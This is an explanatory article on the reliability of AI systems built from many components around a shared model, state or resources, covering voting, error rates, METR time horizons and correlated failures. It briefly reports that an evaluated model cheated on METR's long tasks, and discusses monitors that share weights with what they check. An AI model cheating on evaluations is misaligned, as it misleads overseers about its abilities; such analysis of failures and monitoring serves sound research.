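# Reliability of AI systems assembled from many components around a shared core

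## What is an AI assembled around a shared core?

An assembled system is an AI made of separately built components that together produce its behaviour. Many commercial AI products are built this way. For example, a customer types a question into a web page, and several programs handle it in turn. Some are learned models, others are ordinary software, and different teams may have written them in different years. Usually these components also depend on something in common, such as one language model, one database or one pool of processors, which is called the system's shared core. Sharing a core saves a lot of work, but it also makes the reliability of the whole hard to judge from the reliability of the parts.

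A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can process at once. The instructions, the question, any documents, and the answer as it grows must all fit inside it. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so other components have to store what later calls need and put it back into the window.

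An agent is, roughly, a language model that works in a loop with tools. In its developer documentation, OpenAI uses the word to mean a model together with its instructions and the tools and servers it can call. Agents can also delegate work to subagents. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) defines a subagent as having its own context window, tools and instructions and working under a coordinator.

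### One request through six components

Suppose an appliance retailer runs an assistant on its website, and a customer writes, "My washing machine stopped working after 14 months. Is the repair free?"

The orchestrator, a program that calls the other components in order and passes results between them, receives the message and opens a record of the conversation. It passes the message to the query router, which sorts requests by type and sends this one to the warranty branch rather than sales or delivery. Next, the retriever searches an index of the retailer's documents and returns the forty passages that best match the question. The reranker compares those passages with the question more carefully and keeps five. The orchestrator then places the five passages, the customer's message and some standing instructions in the context window of the language model, which writes the reply.

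In this case the model can't answer without the date of purchase, so it first outputs a request to look up the order. The tool executor runs the lookup in the order database. The orchestrator adds the result to the window and calls the model again. This time the model outputs an answer, which states that the warranty lasts two years and the repair is free, and includes the form.

The retrieval step is called retrieval-augmented generation. According to *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs* (2025), it makes up for a weakness of general training data, which are poorly suited to tasks that need frequently updated knowledge. A retailer can replace a warranty document in an afternoon, far less time than it takes to retrain a model.

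The retailer's engineers wrote three sets of instructions for one language model instead of training separate models for routing and reranking. The assistant's router, its reranker and the component that composes the reply therefore all run on the same weights.

### Three senses of "shared core"

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines one system's dependence on another as the extent to which the second system's dependability affects the first's. This ranges from total dependence to complete independence. A core is therefore shared when several components depend on it. They can depend on it in three respects.

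Components may share a model, meaning the same weights. If the retailer's language model tends to misread the phrase "extended cover", it will probably do so when routing the question, ranking the passages and writing the reply. Running the model on more servers doesn't help, because every copy has the same flaw.

Components may instead share state, which is stored information that more than one of them reads or writes, such as the record of the conversation, the index, notes kept as long-term memory, or the text in the context window. A wrong entry reaches every component that reads it, however different they are internally. For example, two models from different companies will both give the wrong warranty period if they take it from the same outdated page.

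Third, components share resources, which can cause problems even when the information they use is correct. The three components that call the retailer's language model use the same processors and the same cache, which stores intermediate results so the servers don't have to process the same text twice. Their calls also count against one rate limit, the provider's cap on a customer's calls per minute. A burst of routing calls can use up that limit and leave no calls for writing answers.

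These three kinds of sharing come apart. Two different models on one machine share resources and no weights, while two copies of one model in different countries share weights and hardly any resources. Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describe an experiment at Anthropic that shows how much this matters in practice. A team of 1,000 agents, all running an early version of one model, wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The agents shared their weights. They also shared state: a repository of files held the proof, and in a database they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. (Anthropic had reason to provide this. Early attempts at a previous version of the project failed because the agents lost track of the state of the work.)

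At a smaller scale, all the agents had also shared a single machine, which reached its limits at about 100 agents. Memory, disk space or processor time ran out, and the experimenters had to stop or restart more than half of the 100-agent runs. Giving each agent its own lightweight virtual machine removed that bottleneck, but all 1,000 agents still shared the weights, the repository and the database, and every call to the model passed through a gateway outside their machines.

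### From fault to error to failure

Engineers of dependable computers distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which are more or less interchangeable in everyday speech. Their vocabulary goes back to a joint committee formed in 1980. Avižienis and colleagues define a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

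If the retailer extended its warranty from one year to two last spring and nobody removed the old warranty page from the index, the leftover page is a fault. It stays dormant as long as customers ask only about things like delivery times and door hinges. The question about the washing machine activates the fault when the retriever returns the old page among its forty passages, and the system's state now contains an error. If the reranker keeps the page, it enters the context window. The model then compares 14 months with the old limit of 12 and writes a refusal, and the system fails when the customer reads it.

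The same chain also runs inside the system, from one component to the next. When the retriever returns the outdated page, it has failed as a provider of passages, and that failure is an external fault for the reranker. The reranker may then fail too and pass a fault to the language model. So whether an event counts as a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system.

Many errors never become failures. The reranker might place the old page sixth and drop it. Or the order lookup might return a record with the warranty's end date, and the model might use that date instead of the page. Avižienis and colleagues call this kind of protection unintentional redundancy, and they consider it difficult, if not impossible, to build a system without any. It helps, but nobody designed it, and the engineers who maintain the system may not know it is there.

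The vocabulary fits learned components slightly less well. A failure is defined against a standard of correct service, normally a written specification, and no one can write a complete specification for "answer the customer well". Avižienis and colleagues partly allow for this by also counting a service as failed when the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. A reply about the warranty can be checked against the facts, but someone has to judge whether an accurate but confusing reply is a failure. The system's own monitoring may not help either, because in the washing machine case every component ran, responded on time and reported no problem. A system is in silent degradation when its output gets worse while every health check still passes.

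### Where the design comes from

The idea of building an AI out of parts is older than large language models. Researchers had long produced speech recognisers, reasoning programs and speech synthesisers as separate programs, and advocates of systems integration, including Marvin Minsky and Aaron Sloman, wanted to combine them into broader systems. One method was middleware, software that carries messages between programs. Another was the blackboard, a common store where each module posts its partial results and reads those of the others. A blackboard is a shared core in the sense that it holds state shared by the modules. By 2004, the constructionist design methodology provided a formal method for building an AI as a network of named modules that exchange messages of declared types.

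This design is now called a "compound AI system". According to *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025), the term first appeared in a 2024 post from Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research, a university group. In it, Zaharia and colleagues observed that better results were increasingly coming from systems of several components rather than from language models alone. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) reports their definition as any system that tackles AI tasks with multiple interacting components. This broad definition includes pipelines of prompts and teams of agents, but not a model that has merely been trained further without being joined to anything else. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) is stricter and requires explicit control logic, which determines which component processes an input,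 what context it receives and how the results are combined. In the retailer's assistant, the orchestrator handles this logic.

Compound systems differ from single networks in how people improve them. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* explains that the layers of a neural network are differentiable, so backpropagation can adjust all of them together. A compound system includes components that gradients can't pass through, such as a database search, so its builders need other methods. An obvious one is to change a single component and leave the rest alone. Such a change is called a patch. Adding a new component around an old one to correct or extend the system without redesigning it is also a patch.

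*Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) represents a static compound system as a directed acyclic graph *G* = (*V*, *E*). Each node *v* in *V* is a module, and an edge (*u*, *v*) in *E* means that module *u* sends its output to module *v*. (The retailer's tool call returns to the model and would form a loop, but drawing each call to the model as a separate node removes it.) The graph helps trace an error from one module to the next, but it does not show the shared core. The retailer's warranty and delivery branches look independent because no edge connects them, yet both stop if the language model stops. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* comes somewhat closer to representing the core with the formula *f*(*L*, *C*, *D*), where *L* is the core language models, *C* is the components around them and *D* is the design that connects them. However, the formula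 does not record how many components rely on the same member of *L*.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) extend the idea of assembly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to perform any task that humans routinely perform. Their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, in *Distributional AGI Safety*, is that AGI may first appear as a group of agents, none of which is general by itself. In their example, agent A produces a financial report by delegating the search for news and company filings to agent B, agent C extracts the figures, agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and A combines the results, so the group can do what no member can do alone. Their argument is largely economic. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper specialists that are good enough, and progress then consists largely of better routers and orchestrators. Standard protocols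 that let agents find and call one another lower the cost of connecting them.

This is a conjecture about the future, and current evidence is only loosely relevant to it. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem had the same weights and tools and differed only in role, with one lead and 999 helpers, so their success owes more to numbers and coordination than to complementary skills. Anthropic found that a single agent frequently did better than a set of subagents in several companies' deployments. Tomašev and colleagues mention in passing that the agents in a patchwork may be copies of a single base model, which they count as an advantage because it reduces misalignment within the group. But this also matters for reliability, because the safeguards they propose come in layers, which protect well only if their failures are largely uncorrelated. That condition is hard to meet if the monitors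 in those layers are copies of the same model too.

### How leading systems are built now

Assembly is ordinary practice, whether or not the hypothesis is correct. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) offers developers the harness, OpenAI's name for the software it uses around its own models in Codex, its coding agent. The harness manages the context, runs the tools and coordinates subagents. It compacts earlier material as a session approaches the limit of the context window, and it loads tool definitions only when the agent needs them. A sample program in the announcement instructs an agent to investigate faults in an online service and to delegate parts of the analysis to up to three subagents at a time. The program specifies one model for the agent and no separate model for the subagents.

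The pieces belong to more than one company. OpenAI's *Architecture*, a page of documentation for the same product, separates the harness, which OpenAI runs, from the environment where the agent executes commands and from the application server, which is the customer's code. Some tools run on the customer's side, and the agent can be left waiting for a result if the code that handles their calls is unavailable. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes a similar product, with a harness, tool execution and a runtime around the Claude model.

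Such products can also include routers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 at its launch in August 2025 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them for each message. Smaller versions of both models took over once a user reached a usage limit. OpenAI already planned to merge these capabilities into a single model.

Companies that buy AI often end up with a more haphazard structure. Anthropic reports that the designs it sees often start with an intent classifier, then add a fixed pipeline of reasoning steps, separate treatment for different groups of users, separate branches for recommendations, and an orchestrator on top. Typically a different team owns each capability and builds its own agent, so the system's structure mirrors the organisation chart.

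### Four ways to fail

Such a system can fail in ways that a single program, or a set of truly separate ones, mostly would not. One is joint failure, which engineers call common-cause failure, in which several components fail at once for the same reason. If the retailer adds a checker to catch bad answers but runs it on the same weights as the component that writes them, the checker may well accept that component's mistakes.

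Trouble in one component can also cause trouble in others. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, describe such cascades among agents that depend on one another and between the layers of a system, which run from hardware and system software up to the agents. They expect upward cascades to be more likely because the upper layers cannot work without the lower ones.

Another possible problem is starvation, where coordination, checking and record-keeping use up tokens, memory, time and computation that the task itself needs. Xing and Lin point out that redundant models and frequent checks, the usual protections against failure, also take many resources to run. A retailer that checks every answer three times may have too little capacity left to produce the answers.

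The last is damage from patches. Avižienis and colleagues treat every modification of a system in use as development, which can introduce new faults. Suppose an engineer at the retailer shortens the order record to save tokens, dropping the warranty's end date. The change works as intended and makes replies cheaper, but now nothing contradicts the old warranty page in the index.

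## How reliable can the whole be, given its components?

A component's reliability is the probability that it does its job correctly on a given occasion. In a series system, a task succeeds only if all *n* of its steps succeed. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and failures are independent (a failure at one step doesn't change the probability of failure at another), the task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

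Suppose each of the six components in the retailer's assistant is right 99% of the time. All six are then right for about 94% of questions, which a retailer might accept. But a task with 1,000 steps, each 99% reliable, succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the longest task a model can finish with a chosen probability *s*. Its length is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps, where *p* is the model's accuracy on each step. With *s* at 50%, a model that gets 99% of steps right can finish 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right can finish 693, though the two would score almost the same on a test of single steps. But to finish 1,000 steps nine times out of ten, a model must make fewer than one mistake in about 9,500 steps.

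### Voting on each step

Builders can also keep the same model and ask it more than once. Suppose a step takes the majority vote of three independent answers, each right with probability *p*. The step succeeds if all three are right (probability *p*³) or exactly two are (probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*)), for a total of 3*p*² − 2*p*³. At *p* = 0.99 this is 0.9997, and 1,000 steps in a row succeed 74% of the time. Voting makes the step less reliable when *p* is below one half. At *p* = 0.4, for example, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

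A better rule is to keep asking until one answer leads by *k* votes. Suppose there are only two candidate answers, one right and one wrong. Any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins contains some number *j* of wrong votes and *j* + *k* right ones. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and the first sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as probable as the second. Every winning sequence has such a twin, so the same ratio holds for the totals, and the right answer wins with probability

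1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

At *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 steps, so the chance of any error over 1,000 steps is about 0.1%. Voting adds little computation because most votes end quickly.

| Rule, with *p* = 0.99 | Average answers per step | Chance that all 1,000 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 0.004% |
| Majority of three | 3 | 74% |
| Lead of two | 2.04 | 90% |
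| Lead of three | 3.06 | 99.9% |

The last rule does so much better than the majority because it treats a 2–1 split as unsettled and asks again.

It also matters when the vote takes place, because errors have to be caught before they accumulate. If the system runs the whole 1,000-step task three times and compares only the final results, it uses as many answers as a majority vote at each step, but two of the three runs will be right only about six times in a billion.

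### A million steps without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a system around the lead-by-*k* rule to solve the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Earlier work had found that when leading models were asked for the whole list of moves at once, they usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost never with more.

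Meyerson and colleagues made a separate call to the model for every move. The prompt contained the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, and the system passed both to the next call. At each step the system collected at least three answers and accepted one once it was three votes ahead. It also discarded any answer that ran past 750 tokens or broke the required format, which the researchers call red-flagging, because they had noticed that the model's output tended to be long or garbled when its reasoning had gone wrong. The system made all million moves correctly.

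The researchers chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning, after measuring models' error rates on a random sample of steps and estimating what each would cost for a 95% chance of a perfect run. If one answer costs *c* and the task has *s* steps, the expected cost is roughly *csk*/(2*p* − 1), where *k* is the required lead and *p* is the chance that an answer is correct. The required lead grows with the logarithm of *s*, so the total cost grows as *s* ln *s*, not much faster than the number of steps. A lead of three meets the 95% target as long as the model errs on fewer than about one step in 270. The reasoning model o3-mini made fewer mistakes, but its answers cost more, and gpt-4.1-mini was far cheaper overall. The open model gpt-oss-20B had an even lower projected cost, but the researchers rejected it because its hosting service was less reliable, and a run of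 over three million calls depends heavily on the service.

Splitting the task into small steps keeps the cost down. If each call makes *m* moves before a vote, two correct answers must match on all *m*, and the cost rises by a factor of 1/*p*^(*m* − 1), where *p* is the chance of getting a single move right. With *p* = 0.99, that factor is 2.7 for 100 moves per call and about 23,000 for 1,000.

The puzzle suited the method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model never had to plan. A short description of the disks is all the next call needs. Each step has one correct answer, and an ordinary program can check whether two answers match. The steps are also similar, so a sample gives a fair estimate of *p* for the rest. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code can solve the puzzle too, but they wanted to test how far execution scales.

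Little of this is true of the retailer's assistant. Two good replies about a warranty will rarely match word for word, so something has to judge whether they mean the same thing. If that judge is a language model, it adds another component to the series, with its own error rate. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results with a version that also votes on how to split up a task, but they tested it on multiplying large numbers, where a program can again check the answer. Their result is good evidence that voting can control execution errors over very long tasks, but much weaker evidence about work in which choosing the steps is the hard part.

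### Does the error rate stay constant?

All these formulas use a single *p* for every step. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that an equally simple model fitted data on agents doing research-engineering tasks. It is the series formula with minutes in place of steps, so an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. The agent's success rate then falls exponentially with the length of the task and can be described by one number, its half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at half of one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord suggests that this happens because longer tasks contain more subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the task.

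Sinha and colleagues found a different pattern when they followed models step by step. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But the best model in the test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. The researchers scored each update against the model's own previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the decline wasn't just the result of an early mistake carried forward.

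To find the reason, Sinha and colleagues altered the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong. Even with a perfect record, models did somewhat worse at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of the long context. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it arises because models are trained to predict what is likely to follow a given text, and a string of mistakes is likely to be followed by another. Larger models were no less prone to it. Models that reason at length before answering were largely free of it, so it matters less for current agents than for the non-reasoning models in the main experiment.

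Agents' failure rates may still accelerate somewhat during a task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents that make business decisions, also found this acceleration, with a collapse after as few as sixteen self-directed steps. It recommends that operators plan for less reliability than a constant failure rate would predict.

Avoiding self-conditioning also helps explain the success with the Towers of Hanoi. Each call began with a fresh context that contained no history of mistakes, and the error rate per step stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew. Decomposing the task allowed voting on each step and also made it reasonable to assume a constant *p*.

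### METR's time horizons

Ord's data came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it is predicted to succeed 80% of the time. METR runs each agent on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and estimates both horizons from a curve fitted to the agent's success at different task lengths. A horizon measures task difficulty, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may well finish a two-hour task in a few minutes.

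The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. For GPT-5, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had already found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A business that can tolerate one failure in five must therefore give the agent much shorter tasks than the 50% horizon suggests. Most businesses would want greater reliability than that, but METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

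Horizons for newer models are longer and much less certain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

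The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error in them as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but hardly change how fast they double. The tasks are also tidier than most work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares 80% horizons from work inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons extrapolated from a general index of capability, and finds that the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long. METR did not measure those extrapolated horizons, so the comparison is mainly evidence against applying the trend to ordinary work.

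### What the gap between the horizons means

If the failure rate were constant, as the half-life model assumes, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. For GPT-5 that would be 44 minutes, but the actual figure is 25. This wider gap means that success falls more gradually with task length than the half-life model predicts, as if an agent's failure rate dropped after the early part of a task. Ord has since concluded that failure rates probably do decline as a task goes on.

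Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curve can't support this conclusion. If half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the rest have a half-life of 16 hours, the failure rate is constant within every task. But the overall success rate is 73% for one-hour tasks, 45% for four-hour tasks and 36% for eight-hour tasks, because nearly all the successes at eight hours come from the easier kind. The agent appears to become less likely to fail as it works, but the curve has this shape only because the tasks differ. Zhao proves that a curve of the kind METR fits, if it is gradual enough, is compatible with a falling, constant or rising failure rate within each task.

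Repeated runs can help separate these cases. If each task has its own constant failure rate, and the mix of rates is the same at every task length, then two runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as a single run of a two-hour task. In METR's first data release, both runs in a pair succeeded more often than this for the five frontier models, which suggests that the failure rate rises during a task. In the later release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao also gives another possible explanation, that human time only loosely measures how difficult a task is for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) provide separate evidence for this, finding that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks.

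Sinha's experiment is therefore better evidence about what happens within a task than any horizon curve, because it uses the same task at every length. Its weakness is that the task is very simple. A builder who needs to know whether *p* is constant would do best to measure it at early and late steps of the real work.

### Average success and consistency

Differences between tasks also affect what a success rate means. METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks that take a human 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% success rate mostly reflects which tasks the agent can do, and only partly how much its results vary between runs of the same task.

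Two versions of the retailer's assistant might each answer 70% of questions correctly. The first always gets the same seven questions in ten right and the other three wrong. The second has a 70% chance on any question, so it might tell a customer on Monday that the repair is free and on Tuesday that it isn't. Repeating each question until one answer leads by three votes would raise the second assistant's accuracy to 93%, provided its errors are independent, but wouldn't improve the first's. However, the retailer can find out which questions the first assistant gets wrong and send those to a person.

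*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser et al., 2026) proposes measures that show this difference. One of them, outcome consistency, compares how much an agent's results vary between runs of the same task with the most they could vary at that level of accuracy. The first assistant's results don't vary. The second's have a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 on each question, the highest possible for an agent that is right 70% of the time. If the measure didn't divide by this maximum, an agent would seem more consistent merely by becoming very good or very bad.

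Two runs of an agent can also reach the same result by different routes. Rabanser and colleagues measure separately whether an agent uses the same kinds of action from run to run and whether it takes them in the same order. They treat these measures of trajectory consistency as optional, since flexibility is an advantage for some work. Resource consistency matters more in an assembled system. In their example, a data analysis agent uses 1,000 tokens and 3 tool calls on one run, and 50,000 tokens and 47 tool calls on an identical request. Both runs might give the right answer, but the second uses far more of any computing power the agent shares with other components.

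### The assumption of independence

A changing error rate alters the numbers in these formulas, but builders can measure it and allow for it. Whether components fail independently matters more, and the effect depends on how they are arranged. In a series system, shared failures help. If the retailer's six components always failed together, the assistant would be right 99% of the time instead of 94%, because the failures would all affect the same questions. Shared failures remove the benefit of a vote, because three voters that always fail together are right 99% of the time, the same as one voter alone.

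Even partial dependence between the copies' errors removes most of the reliability gained by voting. Suppose the model errs on 1% of answers, and one error in ten comes from a step that every copy gets wrong. Voting cannot correct those steps, which make up 0.1% of the total, so a task of 1,000 steps succeeds at most 37% of the time, however large the required lead. With fully independent errors and a lead of three, the success rate was 99.9%.

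Meyerson and colleagues checked for this before their long run. They ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 random steps, and it got no step wrong both times. That rules out a model whose errors mostly recur, but at roughly one error per thousand answers, each pass would contain only about ten errors, too few to show whether a small fraction recur. In the full run, some steps were much harder than others for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two of the million steps. The actual number was clearly higher when the system accepted long or badly formatted answers, and red-flagging reduced it.

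The researchers suggest rewording the prompt between votes, or using different models, to make errors less alike. Neither would help in the washing machine case, where every voter reads the same outdated page. All three would vote against a free repair, and the retailer could not tell this result from a correct one.

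## Why do components that share a core fail together?

Engineers dealt with common-cause failure long before anyone built AI systems, in power plants and aircraft, which rely on redundancy, meaning spare components that can take over from broken ones. If each of two pumps fails 1% of the times a plant needs it, and the failures are independent, both fail only 0.01% of those times. But the pumps may share a power supply, a maintenance crew or a design flaw. The same problem can then disable both, so the spare tends to fail when the main pump does.

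The beta-factor model is a simple way to put a number on this. Suppose each of two redundant components fails with probability *q*, and a share *β* of those failures comes from causes that disable both. The system loses both components either through a common cause, with probability *βq*, or through two separate faults, with probability ((1 − *β*)*q*)². The total is approximately

*βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)².

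With *q* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.1, the chance that both copies fail is 0.00108, about eleven times the 0.0001 that independence would give. Common causes account for more than nine-tenths of it. A third copy hardly helps, because it reduces only the chance of independent failures, and the chance of losing all three is still about 0.001. Adding more copies can't bring the chance of total failure below *βq*, so here redundancy makes total failure at most ten times rarer than the failure of a single copy. Better components don't remove the problem either. If *q* falls to 0.001 and *β* stays the same, joint failures of two copies are about a hundred times as common as independence predicts.

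The model doesn't explain where common causes come from, and engineers have to estimate *β* from past failures or by judgement. It also assumes that a common cause disables every copy, which fits a power cut better than a difficult question.

### Programs written separately

Unlike pumps, which wear out at different times, copies of a program all contain the same bugs, so redundancy in software requires programs that differ. In 1978 Chen and Avižienis proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs every version and takes a majority vote. This could make the system very reliable if the versions failed independently.

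In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that independently written programs fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes their experiment before repeating it. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, who did not communicate, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A later analysis by the same team traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

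Eckhardt and Lee had published an explanation the year before, which is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Let *θ*(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input *x*. Two programmers who never meet will both fail on that input with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability of a joint failure is

E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*).

The probability that two versions both fail on a random input is the square of the average failure probability plus the variance in difficulty across inputs, where an input's difficulty is the probability that a version fails on it. If the versions failed independently, the probability would be the first term alone. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so versions fail together more often than independence predicts, even when they were developed separately.

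Suppose every version handles 98% of inputs perfectly and, independently of the others, fails half the time on the remaining 2%. Each version then fails on 1% of inputs overall. Two versions fail together on 0.5%, fifty times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent across all inputs, and *β* is about one half. A majority vote of three versions is no more reliable than a single version, because the majority is also wrong half the time on the hard inputs and so fails on 1% of inputs overall.

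### When deliberate diversity helps

In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended this analysis to versions produced by different methods, each with its own difficulty function. The probability that both versions fail is the average of *θ*₁*θ*₂, which equals the product of the averages plus a covariance. If the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, the covariance is positive and the versions fail together more often than independent versions would. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and they fail together less often.

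In the retailer's assistant, a language model might occasionally miscount the months since a purchase. A program that subtracts dates will never do that, but it can't handle a customer who writes "I got it the Easter before last". The two make a good pair because they fail on different inputs. Hiring a second team or switching to another programming language may not change which inputs are hard.

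*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) uses the covariance formula to derive a measure of the dependence between a component that writes something and one that checks it. The measure is the rate at which the checker misses the writer's own mistakes, divided by the rate at which it misses planted mistakes from other sources. If the retailer's checker misses 30% of the errors in the assistant's replies but 5% of planted errors, the ratio is 6. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. Ghanem expects a ratio above 1 when both components use the same model, because a model is less likely to flag the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. This is plausible, but Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet measured it directly across the building, defending and testing of software.

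The ratio is specific to each pair of writer and checker, so the same checker may be independent of one writer and closely tied to another. Organisational separation is a poor substitute for measuring it, because two companies can meet verification standards for technical, managerial and financial independence while licensing the same model. Even a human reviewer loses some independence by reading the machine's verdict before forming a view.

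### Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents

Ron and colleagues gave the 1986 specification to 23 models running in five coding-agent systems, including Claude Code and Codex. They asked each model for a version in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the original screening of 200 tests. Most of the rest produced no program or one that crashed immediately.

On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 versions never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The excess was much larger among versions written in the same language. Each of the three languages had 419 coincident failures, compared with an expected 24 for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal.

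The repeated figure of 419 suggests a single mistake, and the researchers found a likely one in the code. Two of the specification's fifteen launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions computed the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle with the longest side as its diameter also contains them. Programs in all three languages and from several agent systems contained this error.

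Changing the agent system only modestly reduced how often two versions failed on exactly the same inputs. Among pairs in which both versions had failures, this happened in 34 of the 52 pairs from the same system (65%) and 87 of the 158 pairs from different systems (55%). Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That fits some of the smaller faults, such as an ambiguity about how to measure an angle, but the circle error seems more likely to come from the difficulty of the geometry, as Eckhardt and Lee's account predicts.

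Ron and colleagues found that majority voting still reduced failures. Across all 17,296 possible groups of three versions, the mean number of failures was 131, down from 387 for a single version. About 68% of the groups had no failures, compared with 56% of single versions.

A single bad version makes the improvement in the mean look larger than it otherwise would. That version accounts for 10,469 failures, more than half of the experiment's total, and two sound partners can outvote it every time. Voting corrected mistakes peculiar to one version, but it could not correct a mistake that two members of a group shared. No group failed more than 419 times, and the average of 131 is almost exactly what would result if 18 of the 48 versions all failed on the same 419 inputs, so that any group containing two of them failed on all 419. If the versions had failed independently, the average group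 would have failed less than once in a million inputs.

The experiment used one specification and a single attempt per configuration, so another run might produce different counts. But the pattern recurred with 48 versions, which is fairly strong evidence that programs written by coding agents tend to fail together, as those written by human programmers did in 1986.

### How much of the gain from voting survives?

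*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered many more tasks. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests and compared the rest in pairs. If two programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests independently, they should share *F*₁*F*₂/*T* failures on average. For instance, two programs that fail 6 and 5 of 30 tests should share one. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than this on ordinary inputs, and about 72% did on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size.

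A single program solved its problem completely with probability 0.88. Majority voting raised this only slightly, to 0.90 with three programs and 0.91 with five. Nogueira and colleagues found that voting with three programs achieved 43% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, and voting with five achieved 44%.

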